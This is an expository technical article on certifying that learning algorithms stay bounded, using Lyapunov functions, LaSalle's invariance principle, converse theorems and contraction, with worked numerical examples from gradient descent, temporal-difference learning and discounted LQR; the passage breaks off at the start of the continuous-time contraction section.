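# Proving that learning dynamics stay bounded: Lyapunov functions, contraction, input-to-state stability and supermartingales

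## Stating what has to stay bounded

A learning algorithm adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters, in small steps. Each step depends on their current values, and this feedback can make them settle, wander within a limited range, or grow until the computer can no longer represent them. Stability theory can be used to prove that the last outcome won't happen. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov founded it with his 1892 thesis on the stability of motion. Engineers widely adopted it during the Cold War, when they found it could handle aerospace guidance systems too nonlinear for other methods. Researchers now apply it to algorithms that estimate values, tune controllers and train neural networks.

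A proof that learning dynamics stay bounded usually relies on a certificate, which is a function or metric satisfying inequalities that imply the process stays bounded or converges. Lyapunov functions, which decrease along every trajectory, are the oldest kind. Before looking for a certificate, it helps to specify which quantity must stay bounded and in what sense. People who call a learning system "stable" may mean that its parameters converge or that the state of the machine it controls stays bounded, and neither property implies the other.

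### A learning rule as a dynamical system

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that produces the next state from the present one. Many learning algorithms fit a single template of this kind, which goes by the name of stochastic approximation: an iteration that moves by small steps along a noisy estimate of a desired direction. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, write it as

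$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \alpha_k\,\bigl(F(x_k, Y_k) - x_k\bigr).$$

The state $x_k$ is the parameter vector after $k$ updates. $Y_k$ is the random data that arrives at step $k$, $F(x_k, Y_k)$ is the point towards which that data moves the parameters, and the step size $\alpha_k$ (or learning rate) fixes how far along the way they go. Averaging $F$ over the data gives a function $\bar F$, and the update then splits into two parts:

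$$x_{k+1} - x_k = \alpha_k\bigl(\bar F(x_k) - x_k\bigr) + \alpha_k\bigl(F(x_k,Y_k) - \bar F(x_k)\bigr).$$

The first part is the average update and the second is noise with mean zero. An equilibrium is a point $x^*$ with $\bar F(x^*) = x^*$, where the average update vanishes. If one drops the noise and lets the step size go to zero, the iteration turns into a differential equation, the mean ODE:

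$$\dot x(t) = \bar F(x(t)) - x(t).$$

Gradient descent on a quadratic shows most of what can go right and wrong. Take the loss $J(x) = 2x^2$, whose curvature (second derivative) is 4 and whose minimum is at zero. The gradient is $4x$, so a step of size $\beta$ gives

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - 4\beta x_k = (1 - 4\beta)\,x_k.$$

With $\beta = 0.4$, each step multiplies the error by −0.6. The iterate jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, but after 20 steps the error is about 0.00004 times its original size. With $\beta = 0.6$, the multiplier is −1.4, and 20 steps enlarge the error about 837 times. The threshold is $\beta = 0.5$, which agrees with the general condition that Chen and Maguluri give for smooth, strongly convex losses (those whose curvature lies between two positive constants). For these losses, a gradient step brings any two points closer together when the step size is below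 $2/L$, where $L$ is the largest curvature. In several dimensions, the direction with the largest curvature therefore limits the step size, and the error shrinks slowly in much flatter directions. If a second direction has curvature 0.1, a step size of 0.4 shrinks the error there by only 4% per step.

The mean ODE for this loss is $\dot x = -4x$, and its solutions decay to zero from every start. It does not include the step size, so its stability does not rule out divergence at $\beta = 0.6$. Shrinking the step sizes over time fixes this for the quadratic, but not for the loss $J(x) = x^4/4$, whose gradient is $x^3$. The mean ODE $\dot x = -x^3$ also converges from every start. Yet with step sizes $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ and a start at 3, the iterates go to −24, then 6,888, then roughly −100 billion, because the gradient grows faster than the step size shrinks.

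For this reason, convergence proofs usually establish boundedness in a separate step. *The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, under its assumptions on the update and the noise, the parameters converge with probability one if they stay bounded.

### What "bounded" can mean

Let $e_k$ denote the distance from the equilibrium after $k$ steps. There are four standard claims for updates without randomness, listed here from weakest to strongest. Each comes with an update rule that satisfies it but none of the stronger claims.

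| Claim | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | For each start there is a finite $B$ with $e_k \le B$ at every step; $B$ may depend on the start | Quadratic above, $\beta = 0.5$: the iterate flips sign forever |
| Ultimately bounded | Every trajectory enters one fixed region, the same for all starts, and stays there | Quadratic, $\beta = 0.4$, with an arbitrary error of up to 1 in each gradient: the distance ends up below any value greater than 1 |
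| Asymptotically stable | Trajectories that start close to the equilibrium stay close, and they converge to it | Loss $x^4/4$, $\beta = 0.1$, start at 1: distance about 0.07 after 1,000 steps |
| Exponentially stable | $e_k \le C\rho^k e_0$ for some constants $C$ and $\rho < 1$ | Quadratic, $\beta = 0.4$: $e_k = 0.6^k e_0$ |

Boundedness alone is a weak guarantee, since the bound $B$ can be very large. Engineers often want an ultimate bound, because it does not depend on where the system started. The definition of asymptotic stability requires both stability and convergence, because in some systems every trajectory eventually converges to the equilibrium, but some trajectories that start very near it move far away first.

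The ordering in the table also assumes that each claim holds for every start, but many proofs establish only a local version. In the third row, the multiplier is $1 - 0.1x^2$, which has size below 1 only while $x$ is non-zero and lies between about −4.47 and 4.47. A start at 4 converges to zero, while a start at 5 goes to −7.5, then 34.7, then about −4,139. The rule is "asymptotically stable" near the minimum, but that claim does not cover the start at 5.

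Random updates need different statements, three of which are common, because a single unlucky draw can push $e_k$ past almost any limit. A sequence is bounded almost surely if, with probability one, it stays within some finite bound, which may differ from run to run. It is bounded in mean square if the average of $e_k^2$ over all possible runs stays below the same constant at every step. A high-probability bound gives, for each tolerated failure rate $\delta$, a number $B$ such that $e_k \le B$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, either at one chosen step or at all steps simultaneously.

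These conditions can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest, and it is easy to prove one while needing another. Suppose each gradient step uses one of two batches, chosen by a fair coin. Their losses have curvatures 5 and 1, and both have their minimum at zero. With a step size of 0.6, each step multiplies the error by −2 or 0.4. The average multiplier is −0.8, so the mean error shrinks. A typical run of 20 steps draws each batch ten times, which shrinks the error to about 0.11 of its starting value. In the long run the error converges to zero with probability one, so it is bounded almost surely. But the mean *squared* error grows by a factor of 2.08 at every step, so it is unbounded. After 20 steps it is about 2.3 million times its starting value, and nearly half of that comes from the roughly one in a million runs that draw the curvature-5 batch every time.

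Conversely, a learning rule can be bounded in mean square but not almost surely. If we add Gaussian noise of variance 1 to every gradient in the earlier example, the quadratic with curvature 4 and step size 0.4, the mean squared error settles at 0.25. With a step size of 0.1 it settles at about 0.016, consistent with Chen and Maguluri's result that a constant step size leaves an error floor roughly proportional to the step size. But Gaussian noise has no largest value, so in an endless run the error will eventually exceed any given level.

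A mean-square bound gives a high-probability bound at a single step. By Chebyshev's inequality, an error with mean square 0.25 exceeds 5 with probability at most 0.25/25, or 1%. The conversion is poor for whole runs, since adding up a 1% risk over a hundred steps gives a useless bound of 100%. A high-probability bound that covers all steps at once, for every failure rate, is equivalent to almost sure boundedness, but also gives a numerical bound for each rate.

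There are also claims weaker than boundedness. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (2025) points out that one can still measure the stability of a random system by its expected time to failure. The state may eventually leave the safe region, and this measure gives only the average time until it does. That may be enough for a machine with a ten-year service life.

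A long run without divergence does not prove any of these claims. Every finite run is bounded, including the one that enlarged its error 837 times. On the quadratic, a step size of 0.50001 gives a multiplier of −1.00004. This enlarges the error by about half over 10,000 steps, which could look like harmless oscillation on a plot, but by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{17}$ over a million steps. More runs would not prove the claims either. A thousand runs with the two batches would almost certainly miss the sequence that dominates the mean square, and any number of starts between −4 and 4 on the quartic would miss what happens at 5. A run can refute a stated bound by exceeding it, but proving a bound requires an argument that covers every step, every start in the region of interest, and the whole distribution of the noise.

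### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Several of the later proofs concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, probabilities for the next state $s'$ that depend only on the present state and action, and a reward $r$ at each step. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given the state. For the same setting, control theorists call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, write $x$ and $u$ for states and actions, and minimise costs instead of maximising rewards (Murphy 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

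The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The value function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from each starting state,

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Bigr],$$

and it satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state equals the expected reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. For a single state that pays 1 forever, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation reads $V = 1 + 0.9V$, so $V = 10$.

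When the transition probabilities are unknown, a program can estimate the values from experience. Temporal-difference learning does so after each observed step with the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,\bigl[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each update moves the estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate, a practice with the name of bootstrapping. In the one-state example the update becomes $V \leftarrow V + \eta(1 - 0.1V)$, which has its equilibrium at 10 and multiplies the error by $1 - 0.1\eta$ each time. That is the quadratic again, with curvature 0.1. With many states and a separate table entry for each, the method still converges under suitable conditions, but when a shared set of parameters has to represent all the values, bootstrapping can make the estimates diverge.

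Whether the estimates stay bounded depends partly on where the data comes from. On-policy learning estimates the value of a decision rule, or policy, from data that the same policy produced, while off-policy learning uses data from another policy. Chen and Maguluri list advantages of off-policy learning, including that a program can explore with one policy while evaluating another and can reuse old data. The drawback is a mismatch between the states in the data and the states the evaluated policy would visit.

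### Bounded parameters and an unbounded plant

Suppose now that the learner's parameters stay bounded, and converge to exactly the right values. The plant can still run away. de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The plant is linear, $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$, and the controller minimises the sum of $\gamma^k(x_k^\top Q x_k + u_k^\top R u_k)$, a standard problem whose optimal policy has the form $u = Kx$. Their numbers are

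$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -0.97 & 0 \\ 3.88 & 0.97 \end{bmatrix},\quad B = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix},\quad Q = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{bmatrix},\quad R = 5.$$

For discount factors between 0.02 and 0.12, the optimal policy makes the plant unstable. Working through the example at $\gamma = 0.05$ gives $K \approx (0.133,\ 0.017)$, and the matrix $A + BK$, which governs the plant under this policy, has an eigenvalue of about 1.026. In the long run, the state grows by about 2.6% per step, or about 13-fold in 100 steps. The eigenvalues of $A$ are ±0.97, so without a controller the state would decay to zero.

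The reason is the discounting. If the state grows by a factor of $g$ per step, its cost grows by a factor of $g^2$ and its discounted cost changes by a factor of $\gamma g^2$. The total stays finite as long as $g$ is below $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, which is about 4.5 for $\gamma = 0.05$. A finite optimal cost therefore proves that a fictitious system with matrix $\sqrt{\gamma}(A + BK)$ is stable, but the real plant's matrix is $A + BK$. For discount factors close enough to 1, the real plant is stable too, but the convenient tests for "close enough" can be very cautious. One test from the earlier literature, which uses the optimal cost as a Lyapunov function for the real plant, certifies stability in this example only for $\gamma$ of at least 0.97. A new test by de Brusse and colleagues certifies it down to 0.30. The plant is stable for every $\gamma$ above 0.12.

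A discount factor of 0.05 is far below what most people would choose in reinforcement learning, so the example is weak evidence of how often the problem arises. It does show that improving the learner's convergence cannot remove the problem, because here the learner has nothing left to learn. A related problem arises in continuous time, where the Bellman equation becomes a differential equation with possibly several solutions. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) proves for the linear-quadratic case that at most one of these solutions gives a stable closed loop, and that with fast enough discounting none does. An algorithm could therefore satisfy the equation exactly with a solution that destabilises the plant.

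The gain $K$ can also grow without bound while the plant's state stays bounded. While the plant rests at zero, the control signal $u = Kx$ is zero whatever $K$ is. If noise makes the entries of $K$ drift upwards during that time, the drift has no effect on the plant until something disturbs it.

The two questions have been studied separately partly because different people ask them. *Reinforcement learning for control* (Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) observed that artificial intelligence researchers concentrate on performance under a reward function they are free to choose, whereas control engineers put stability first. Discounting is popular with artificial intelligence researchers because it helps their algorithms converge, but it can also destabilise the plant. *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2021) states that plain reinforcement learning controllers do not guarantee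 stability, and that guaranteeing it requires adding something to them.

How much one has to prove depends on when the learning takes place. If it happens offline, on recorded data, the plant runs only under the final controller, so one can prove that the parameters converge and then analyze the final policy separately. If it happens online, the plant runs under every intermediate policy, including the poor early ones, and its state determines the data for the next update. Buşoniu and colleagues listed as an open question how to ensure that every policy produced during learning keeps the plant stable, especially when the environment is random. In online learning, the parameters and the plant's state together form the state of one dynamical system, and bounding either generally requires bounding the other.

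## Proving boundedness with a Lyapunov function

Lyapunov's second method can show that a learning rule stays bounded without solving its equations, which nobody knows how to do for most nonlinear rules. It uses a function of the state that never increases as the state moves and takes low values only in a bounded region. If the state starts where the function is low, it can't leave that region.

The method was neglected for half a century after the 1892 thesis. In a 1964 symposium paper, *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, Joseph LaSalle recalled that Soviet researchers rediscovered it in the mid-1940s and had a virtual monopoly on its use for more than a decade. In the United States, Kalman and Bertram (1960) wrote a self-contained account for engineers, with one paper on differential equations and a companion on difference equations, the discrete-time kind that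 learning algorithms follow.

### The theorem and its proof

Take a system $\dot x = f(x)$ with an equilibrium at zero. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, define a global Lyapunov function as a continuously differentiable function $V$ with these properties:

- $V(0) = 0$, and $V(x) > 0$ everywhere else.
- $V(x) \to \infty$ as $\|x\| \to \infty$.
- $\dot V(x) = \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) \le 0$ for every $x$.

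The quantity $\dot V(x)$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the state passes through $x$. We can compute it from $V$ and $f$ alone using the chain rule, so we can check the third property without knowing any trajectory.

To prove boundedness, let a trajectory start at $x(0)$ and write $c = V(x(0))$. Since $V$ never increases along the trajectory, the state stays in the sublevel set $\{x : V(x) \le c\}$. Since $V(x)$ grows without limit as $\|x\|$ does, there is a radius $R$ beyond which $V$ exceeds $c$. The sublevel set therefore lies inside a ball of radius $R$, and so does the whole trajectory. The trajectory also cannot blow up in finite time, because a solution can stop existing at a finite time only by going to infinity (LaSalle, 1966, *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability*).

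The argument doesn't use the first property. It needs only that $V$ grows without bound as the state does and never increases along trajectories, so it works even when the equilibrium is unknown. The first property adds stability near the equilibrium. For any small sphere around zero, a trajectory that starts close enough to zero has an initial value of $V$ below the minimum of $V$ on the sphere. Since $V$ never increases, the trajectory can't cross the sphere. If $\dot V$ is strictly negative away from zero, every trajectory also converges to zero.

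For a rate, one has to compare $V$ with distance. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, give a standard condition. In its quadratic form, if $k_1\|x\|^2 \le V(x) \le k_2\|x\|^2$ and $\dot V(x) \le -k_3\|x\|^2$ for positive constants, then

$$\|x(t)\| \le \sqrt{k_2/k_1}\; e^{-k_3 t/(2k_2)}\,\|x(0)\|.$$

Kellett (2015) warns in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* that, without the two-sided comparison, exponential decrease of $V$ does not guarantee exponential decay of the state. For $\dot x = -x^3$, the function $W = e^{-1/(2x^2)}$, with $W(0) = 0$, satisfies $\dot W = -W$, yet $x$ decays only like $1/\sqrt{2t}$.

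### What each condition contributes

Growth at infinity is the easiest condition to forget. Consider $\dot x = x^3 - x$ with $V = x^2/(1+x^4)$. This $V$ is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and

$$\dot V = -\frac{2x^2(1-x^2)^2(1+x^2)}{(1+x^4)^2} \le 0.$$

A trajectory that starts at 2 nevertheless reaches infinity at time 0.14, while $V$ falls from 0.24 towards zero, as the third property requires. The sublevel set for 0.24 consists of a small interval around zero and all points at or beyond ±2, so a trajectory can stay inside it and still be unbounded.

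Physical energy can fail in the same way. LaSalle considered a damped spring with restoring force $ax + bx^2$. Friction always reduces its energy, but beyond $x = -a/b$ the force points outwards and the energy has no lower limit. A spring released from rest there moves off to infinity while losing energy.

If $V$ decreases only outside some ball, trajectories are ultimately bounded. Let $c$ be the largest value of $V$ on the ball. Wherever $V$ exceeds $c$, the state is outside the ball and $V$ is decreasing, so each trajectory enters the sublevel set $\{V \le c\}$ (or, if it only approaches that set gradually, any slightly larger sublevel set) and can't leave it again. For example, take $\dot x = -x + 3\sin x$ with $V = x^2$. Then $\dot V \le -2|x|(|x| - 3)$, which is negative when $|x| > 3$, so every trajectory ends up between −3 and 3. The equilibrium at zero is unstable, and other trajectories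 settle near ±2.28. In more than one dimension, the guaranteed region can be much larger than the ball, because it has to be a full sublevel set of $V$.

A third complication is that $\dot V$ may be zero away from the equilibrium. This happens with momentum, a variant of gradient descent in which each step carries over part of the previous one. In continuous time, the parameter then moves like a ball rolling with friction on the loss surface:

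$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = -J'(x) - \delta v.$$

The total energy $V = J(x) + v^2/2$ satisfies $\dot V = -\delta v^2$, so it never increases, which proves boundedness for the loss $J = 2x^2$. This does not prove convergence, because $\dot V$ is zero whenever the ball is at rest, at any $x$.

LaSalle's invariance principle closes this gap when neither $f$ nor $V$ depends on time. A bounded trajectory then converges to the largest invariant set on which $\dot V = 0$, where "invariant" means that trajectories starting in the set remain in it. For the rolling ball, $\dot V = 0$ requires $v = 0$, and keeping $v = 0$ requires $\dot v = -4x = 0$. Only the minimum satisfies both conditions, so the ball converges to it.

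The principle does not prove boundedness by itself. In LaSalle's general statement, a trajectory approaches either this set or infinity, so one still needs bounded sublevel sets to rule out infinity. The principle can also fail when the dynamics change over time. LaSalle's counterexample is an oscillator with exponentially growing friction, $\ddot x + (2 + e^t)\dot x + x = 0$. Its energy never increases, but the solution $x = 1 + e^{-t}$ approaches 1 instead of 0 because the growing friction slows it too quickly. He showed that solutions do converge to 0 if the friction stays between two positive constants. A step size that shrinks too quickly has the same effect as the growing friction. Under $\dot x = -e^{-t}x$, the error never falls below about 37% of its starting value.

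### Searching for a function

It makes sense to try the cheap candidates first. For gradient descent in continuous time, $\dot x = -\nabla J(x)$, the loss satisfies $\dot J = -\|\nabla J\|^2$, so it never increases. If it also grows without limit in every direction, the parameters are bounded. Some common losses don't. With the classification loss $\log(1 + e^{-x})$ and a start at zero, the loss falls forever and the parameter reaches about 6.9 at time 1,000 and 13.8 at time 1,000,000. It has no upper limit. (The losses of deep networks raise further problems, which come up in the section on training them.)

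The squared distance to the equilibrium is another natural candidate. It works whenever the update always has a component pointing towards the equilibrium, as it does for convex losses with a single minimum. But many learning rules do not follow the gradient of any loss, and for these both candidates can fail. A small example is the linear system $\dot x = Ax$ with

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

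The second parameter decays on its own, and while it is non-zero it pushes the first. Both eigenvalues are −1, so both parameters eventually decay to zero. From the start $(0, 1)$, the solution is $x(t) = e^{-t}(4t,\, 1)$. Its norm falls to 0.97, then rises to about 1.52 around time 1 before decaying. Squared distance is therefore not a Lyapunov function for this system.

The next candidate is a general quadratic, $V(x) = x^\top P x$, where $P$ is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that $V$ is positive except at zero. Its derivative is $\dot V = x^\top(A^\top P + PA)x$. One therefore picks a positive definite matrix $Q$ and solves the Lyapunov equation

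$$A^\top P + PA = -Q.$$

With $Q$ equal to the identity matrix, the equation comes down to three conditions on the entries of $P$: $-2p_{11} = -1$, $4p_{11} - 2p_{12} = 0$ and $8p_{12} - 2p_{22} = -1$. Solving them in turn gives

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 4.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad V(x) = \tfrac12(x_1 + 2x_2)^2 + \tfrac52 x_2^2, \qquad \dot V = -\|x\|^2.$$

Along the trajectory from $(0, 1)$, $V$ falls from 4.5 to 2.77 by time 1, even though the norm rises by half. The sublevel sets of $V$ are tilted ellipses, and the trajectory enters smaller and smaller ones while moving away from the origin.

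The eigenvalues of $P$ are about 0.264 and 4.736. Using these as $k_1$ and $k_2$ in the rate condition above guarantees that $\|x(t)\| \le 4.24\,e^{-0.106t}\|x(0)\|$. This bound is loose, since $\|x(t)\|$ never exceeds 1.57 times its initial value and eventually decays almost ten times as fast as the bound.

This search always succeeds for a stable linear system. For any positive definite $Q$, the equation has a positive definite solution $P$ if and only if the equilibrium is asymptotically stable, a result Kellett traces to Lyapunov. Standard numerical packages solve the equation. For a nonlinear system, one can take $A$ to be the matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium. If that matrix is stable, the resulting quadratic is a Lyapunov function near the equilibrium.

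The certified region may be small, though. Suppose a nonlinear system has the $A$ above as its linearization at the equilibrium, and $V$ decreases only inside the unit disc. Trajectories can leave the disc while $V$ is still decreasing, so the certified region is only the largest sublevel set of $V$ that fits inside the disc. This set is an ellipse that extends only 0.24 from the origin in its narrowest direction.

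If quadratics don't suffice and $f$ is a polynomial, sum-of-squares optimization is the next method to try. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of polynomials can't be negative. The formula for $V$ above is such a sum, and so is $-\dot V = x_1^2 + x_2^2$. Software can search for a polynomial $V$ such that $V$ and $-\dot V$ are both sums of squares, because the search reduces to a convex optimization over matrices. A sum of squares can be zero away from the origin, so the software usually requires $V$ to exceed a small positive quadratic there.

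The matrix needed to check a polynomial grows quickly with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree 6 in 10 variables, the general method needs a matrix with 286 rows. With 50 variables it needs 23,426 rows, and learning algorithms often have many more than 50 parameters. Alfarano and colleagues ran a Python counterpart of a standard sum-of-squares tool on about 65,000 random polynomial systems with two or three equations. It found a Lyapunov function for 1.1% of them. Many of the others may not have had one, because the team had removed only the systems with an obvious instability. But a transformer that the team trained to guess formulas found functions for 11.8% of the same systems, with a separate program checking each guess. The sum-of-squares tool therefore missed at least nine in ten of the systems that had a Lyapunov function.

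Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a stable polynomial system need not have a polynomial Lyapunov function. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo gave an example in 2011:

$$\dot x = -x + xy, \qquad \dot y = -y.$$

Every trajectory converges to zero, but from $(10, 10)$ the first coordinate rises to about 8,100 before it decays. From $(k, k)$ with $k > 1$, it peaks at $e^{k-1}$. For large enough $k$, a polynomial $V$ that grows at infinity would be larger at this peak than at the start, so it can't decrease along all trajectories. The function $V = \ln(1 + x^2) + y^2$ works because the logarithm grows slowly enough.

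### A function exists, but the proof doesn't provide one

Converse theorems give conditions under which a stable system must have a Lyapunov function. José Luis Massera proved the first one for asymptotic stability in 1949, and according to Kellett, researchers had settled most of the classical cases by the end of the 1950s. If the equilibrium of $\dot x = f(x)$ is asymptotically stable and $f$ is continuous, a smooth Lyapunov function exists on the whole set of starting points whose trajectories converge to it.

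Massera's construction explains both why the function exists and why the theorem is of little help in finding it. Let $\phi(\tau, x)$ be the state at time $\tau$ after a start at $x$, and define

$$V(x) = \int_0^\infty \alpha\bigl(\|\phi(\tau, x)\|\bigr)\,d\tau,$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function chosen to make the integral finite. $V$ adds up the distance from the equilibrium over the trajectory's entire future. As time passes, less of that future remains, so $V$ falls at the rate $\alpha(\|x\|)$. For the linear example, taking $\alpha(s) = s^2$ gives exactly the quadratic found above, with $V = 4.5$ at $(0, 1)$. For a nonlinear system, however, computing the integral requires the solutions from every start for all time. Anyone who had those wouldn't need a Lyapunov function.

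Alfarano and colleagues say that converse theorems give "no clue on how to find" a Lyapunov function. Kellett still sees a use for them and compares them to Claude Shannon's coding theorem, which gave engineers a standard to aim for by proving, without constructing any, that good codes exist. Once someone has established stability by other means, a converse theorem also lets them begin a longer proof with "let $V$ be a Lyapunov function".

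Some edge cases are exceptions. If an equilibrium is stable but trajectories don't converge to it, a Lyapunov function may have to depend on time even when the system does not. In discrete time, a discontinuous update rule, such as one that switches abruptly between two actions, may be asymptotically stable without having a smooth Lyapunov function. Kellett's survey includes the result that a smooth function exists if and only if the stability persists under sufficiently small perturbations of the rule.

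### From continuous time to discrete steps

Learning algorithms take steps, so the function has to decrease over a whole step, not just at an instant. For the linear example with step size $\beta$, the update is $x_{k+1} = x_k + \beta A x_k$, and the change in $V$ is

$$V(x_{k+1}) - V(x_k) = -\beta\|x_k\|^2 + \beta^2 (Ax_k)^\top P (Ax_k).$$

The first term is the decrease from continuous time. The second is the increase caused by moving in a straight line instead of following the trajectory. It is at most $4.736\,\beta^2\|x_k\|^2$, and it reaches this maximum in some directions. $V$ therefore decreases from every state exactly when $\beta$ is below $1/4.736$, or about 0.21.

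The same calculation works for other functions if their curvature is limited. $V$ is $L$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and then

$$V(x + \beta f(x)) \le V(x) + \beta\,\dot V(x) + \tfrac{L}{2}\beta^2\|f(x)\|^2.$$

The decrease is proportional to $\beta$ and the error to $\beta^2$, so $V$ still decreases if the step is small enough, but how small may depend on the state. For $\dot x = -x^3$ and $V = x^2$, which has $L = 2$, the inequality guarantees a decrease only when $\beta < 2/x^2$. No fixed step size satisfies this everywhere, which is why the quartic loss diverged from distant starting points. A global proof with a fixed step size also needs $\|f(x)\|^2$ to grow no faster than the decrease $|\dot V(x)|$.

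The smoothness of $V$ matters most when the updates are noisy. In the rule $x_{k+1} = (1-\beta)x_k \pm \beta$, a fair coin picks the sign. With $V = x^2$, the expected value after a step is $(1-\beta)^2x^2 + \beta^2$, so the average of $x^2$ settles at $\beta/(2-\beta)$, which is 0.053 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.005 for $\beta = 0.01$. The function $V = |x|$ has a kink at zero. From zero, the noise raises $|x|$ by $\beta$ whichever way the coin falls, so the two outcomes don't cancel. The bound that covers all states is $(1-\beta)|x| + \beta$, which settles at 1 for every step size. This still proves that the average error is bounded, but doesn't show that smaller steps reduce it.

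Chen and Maguluri point out that, in stochastic approximation generally, a function that works for the mean ODE usually can't be applied directly to the noisy, discrete iteration. The difficult case in reinforcement learning is when distance is measured by the largest absolute error over all coordinates, which is a natural choice there but isn't smooth. They replace the square of this error with a smooth function that stays within a constant factor of it, although this gives slightly weaker constants.

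### When the search fails

The quadratic $V$ certifies step sizes below 0.21, but the iteration is stable for all step sizes below 2. Its matrix is $I + \beta A$, whose eigenvalues both equal $1 - \beta$, and their absolute value is below 1 exactly when $\beta$ lies between 0 and 2. At $\beta = 1$ the iteration reaches zero from any start within two steps, but $V$ can increase along the way. For example, the iteration goes from $(0, 1)$ to $(4, 0)$ and then to zero, and $V$ rises from 4.5 to 8 on the first step.

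The rise shows only that this $V$ is the wrong function for that step size. In discrete time the Lyapunov equation becomes $M^\top P M - P = -Q$, with $M = I + \beta A$. This equation also has a positive definite solution $P$ for every stable $M$. With $\beta = 1$ and $Q$ equal to the identity, the solution gives $V = x_1^2 + 17x_2^2$. Starting from $(0, 1)$, this function falls from 17 to 16 and then to 0.

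More generally, $V_c = x_1^2 + c\,x_2^2$ with $c > 4$ proves boundedness for every step size below $2 - 4/\sqrt{c}$. This limit is 1.6 for $c = 100$ and 1.96 for $c = 10{,}000$. Larger values of $c$ give weaker bounds, because $V_c$ only guarantees that the norm grows by at most a factor of $\sqrt{c}$, which is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. The norm can indeed grow substantially. At a step size of 1.5, it rises from 1 to about 6 when the start is $(0, 1)$. No single function of this kind works for all step sizes below 2, since by continuity it would also prove boundedness at 2, where the norm grows without limit.

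Failing to find a Lyapunov function is therefore not by itself evidence of divergence. The certified range depends on the function as well as the system, and the gap can be large, as it was for the discount factors of de Brusse and colleagues. A checker may also fail to verify a correct function. When Alfarano and colleagues gave their sum-of-squares checker functions they knew to be correct, it timed out on 10.4% of them after ten minutes and on 4.7% after an hour.

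Proving instability takes a separate argument. A linear iteration is unstable if it has an eigenvalue of size above 1, which happens here for any $\beta$ above 2. For nonlinear differential equations, the Soviet mathematician Nikolai Chetaev proved a counterpart to Lyapunov's theorem. Suppose that a region has the equilibrium on its boundary and that, near the equilibrium, $V$ and $\dot V$ are positive inside the region and $V$ is zero on its boundary. Then trajectories that start in the region, however close to the equilibrium, move away from it, so the equilibrium is unstable. If we find neither kind of function, the question stays open, and the usual next step is to try a different class of functions or, as with $V_c$, change the relative scale of the coordinates.

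## Proving boundedness by contraction

A learning rule is contracting if the distance between any two of its trajectories, measured in some fixed metric, shrinks at a guaranteed rate. If one trajectory stays bounded, so do all the others. The proof compares trajectories only with each other, so it does not require knowing the equilibrium, which is often what the algorithm is meant to find.

### Banach's fixed-point theorem

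The discrete-time version is about a century old. Suppose that an update $x_{k+1} = F(x_k)$ satisfies

$$\|F(x) - F(y)\| \le \rho\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

with a constant $\rho < 1$. Stefan Banach proved that $F$ then has exactly one fixed point, and that the iterates converge to it from every start, with the error shrinking by at least the factor $\rho$ per step. Chen and Maguluri state the theorem for an arbitrary norm. Reinforcement learning needs this generality, because the Bellman update contracts in the largest absolute error over all states.

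Each step is at most $\rho$ times as long as the one before, so the step lengths add up to at most $\|x_1 - x_0\|/(1-\rho)$. The iterates therefore stay in a ball of that radius around $x_0$, and they converge because the remaining path length goes to zero. The limit is a fixed point. There can't be a second one, since $F$ would leave the distance between the two unchanged instead of shrinking it.

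A single update therefore gives a numerical bound. In the one-state example with reward 1 and discount factor 0.9, the update is $F(V) = 1 + 0.9V$. The first step from zero has length 1, so the estimate never moves further than $1/(1 - 0.9) = 10$ from zero, and the fixed point is exactly 10.

An update that brings every pair of points closer together can still produce unbounded iterates. One example is $F(x) = \sqrt{1 + x^2}$, which starting from zero produces 1, $\sqrt2$, $\sqrt3$ and so on, reaching 100 after 10,000 steps. The shrinking factor approaches 1 as $x$ grows, so no single $\rho < 1$ works everywhere.

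### The condition in continuous time

*Weak and Semi-Contraction for Network Systems and Diffusively-Coupled Oscillators* (Jafarpour, Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo, 2020) traces the continuous-time theory to the mathematicians Lewis and Demidovič. In 1998, Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine published the version that became standard in control engineering. They analysed tiny gaps between neighbouring trajectories. For a system $\dot x = f(x,t)$, such a gap $\delta x$ satisfies $\delta\dot x = Df\,\delta x$, where $Df$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to $x$.

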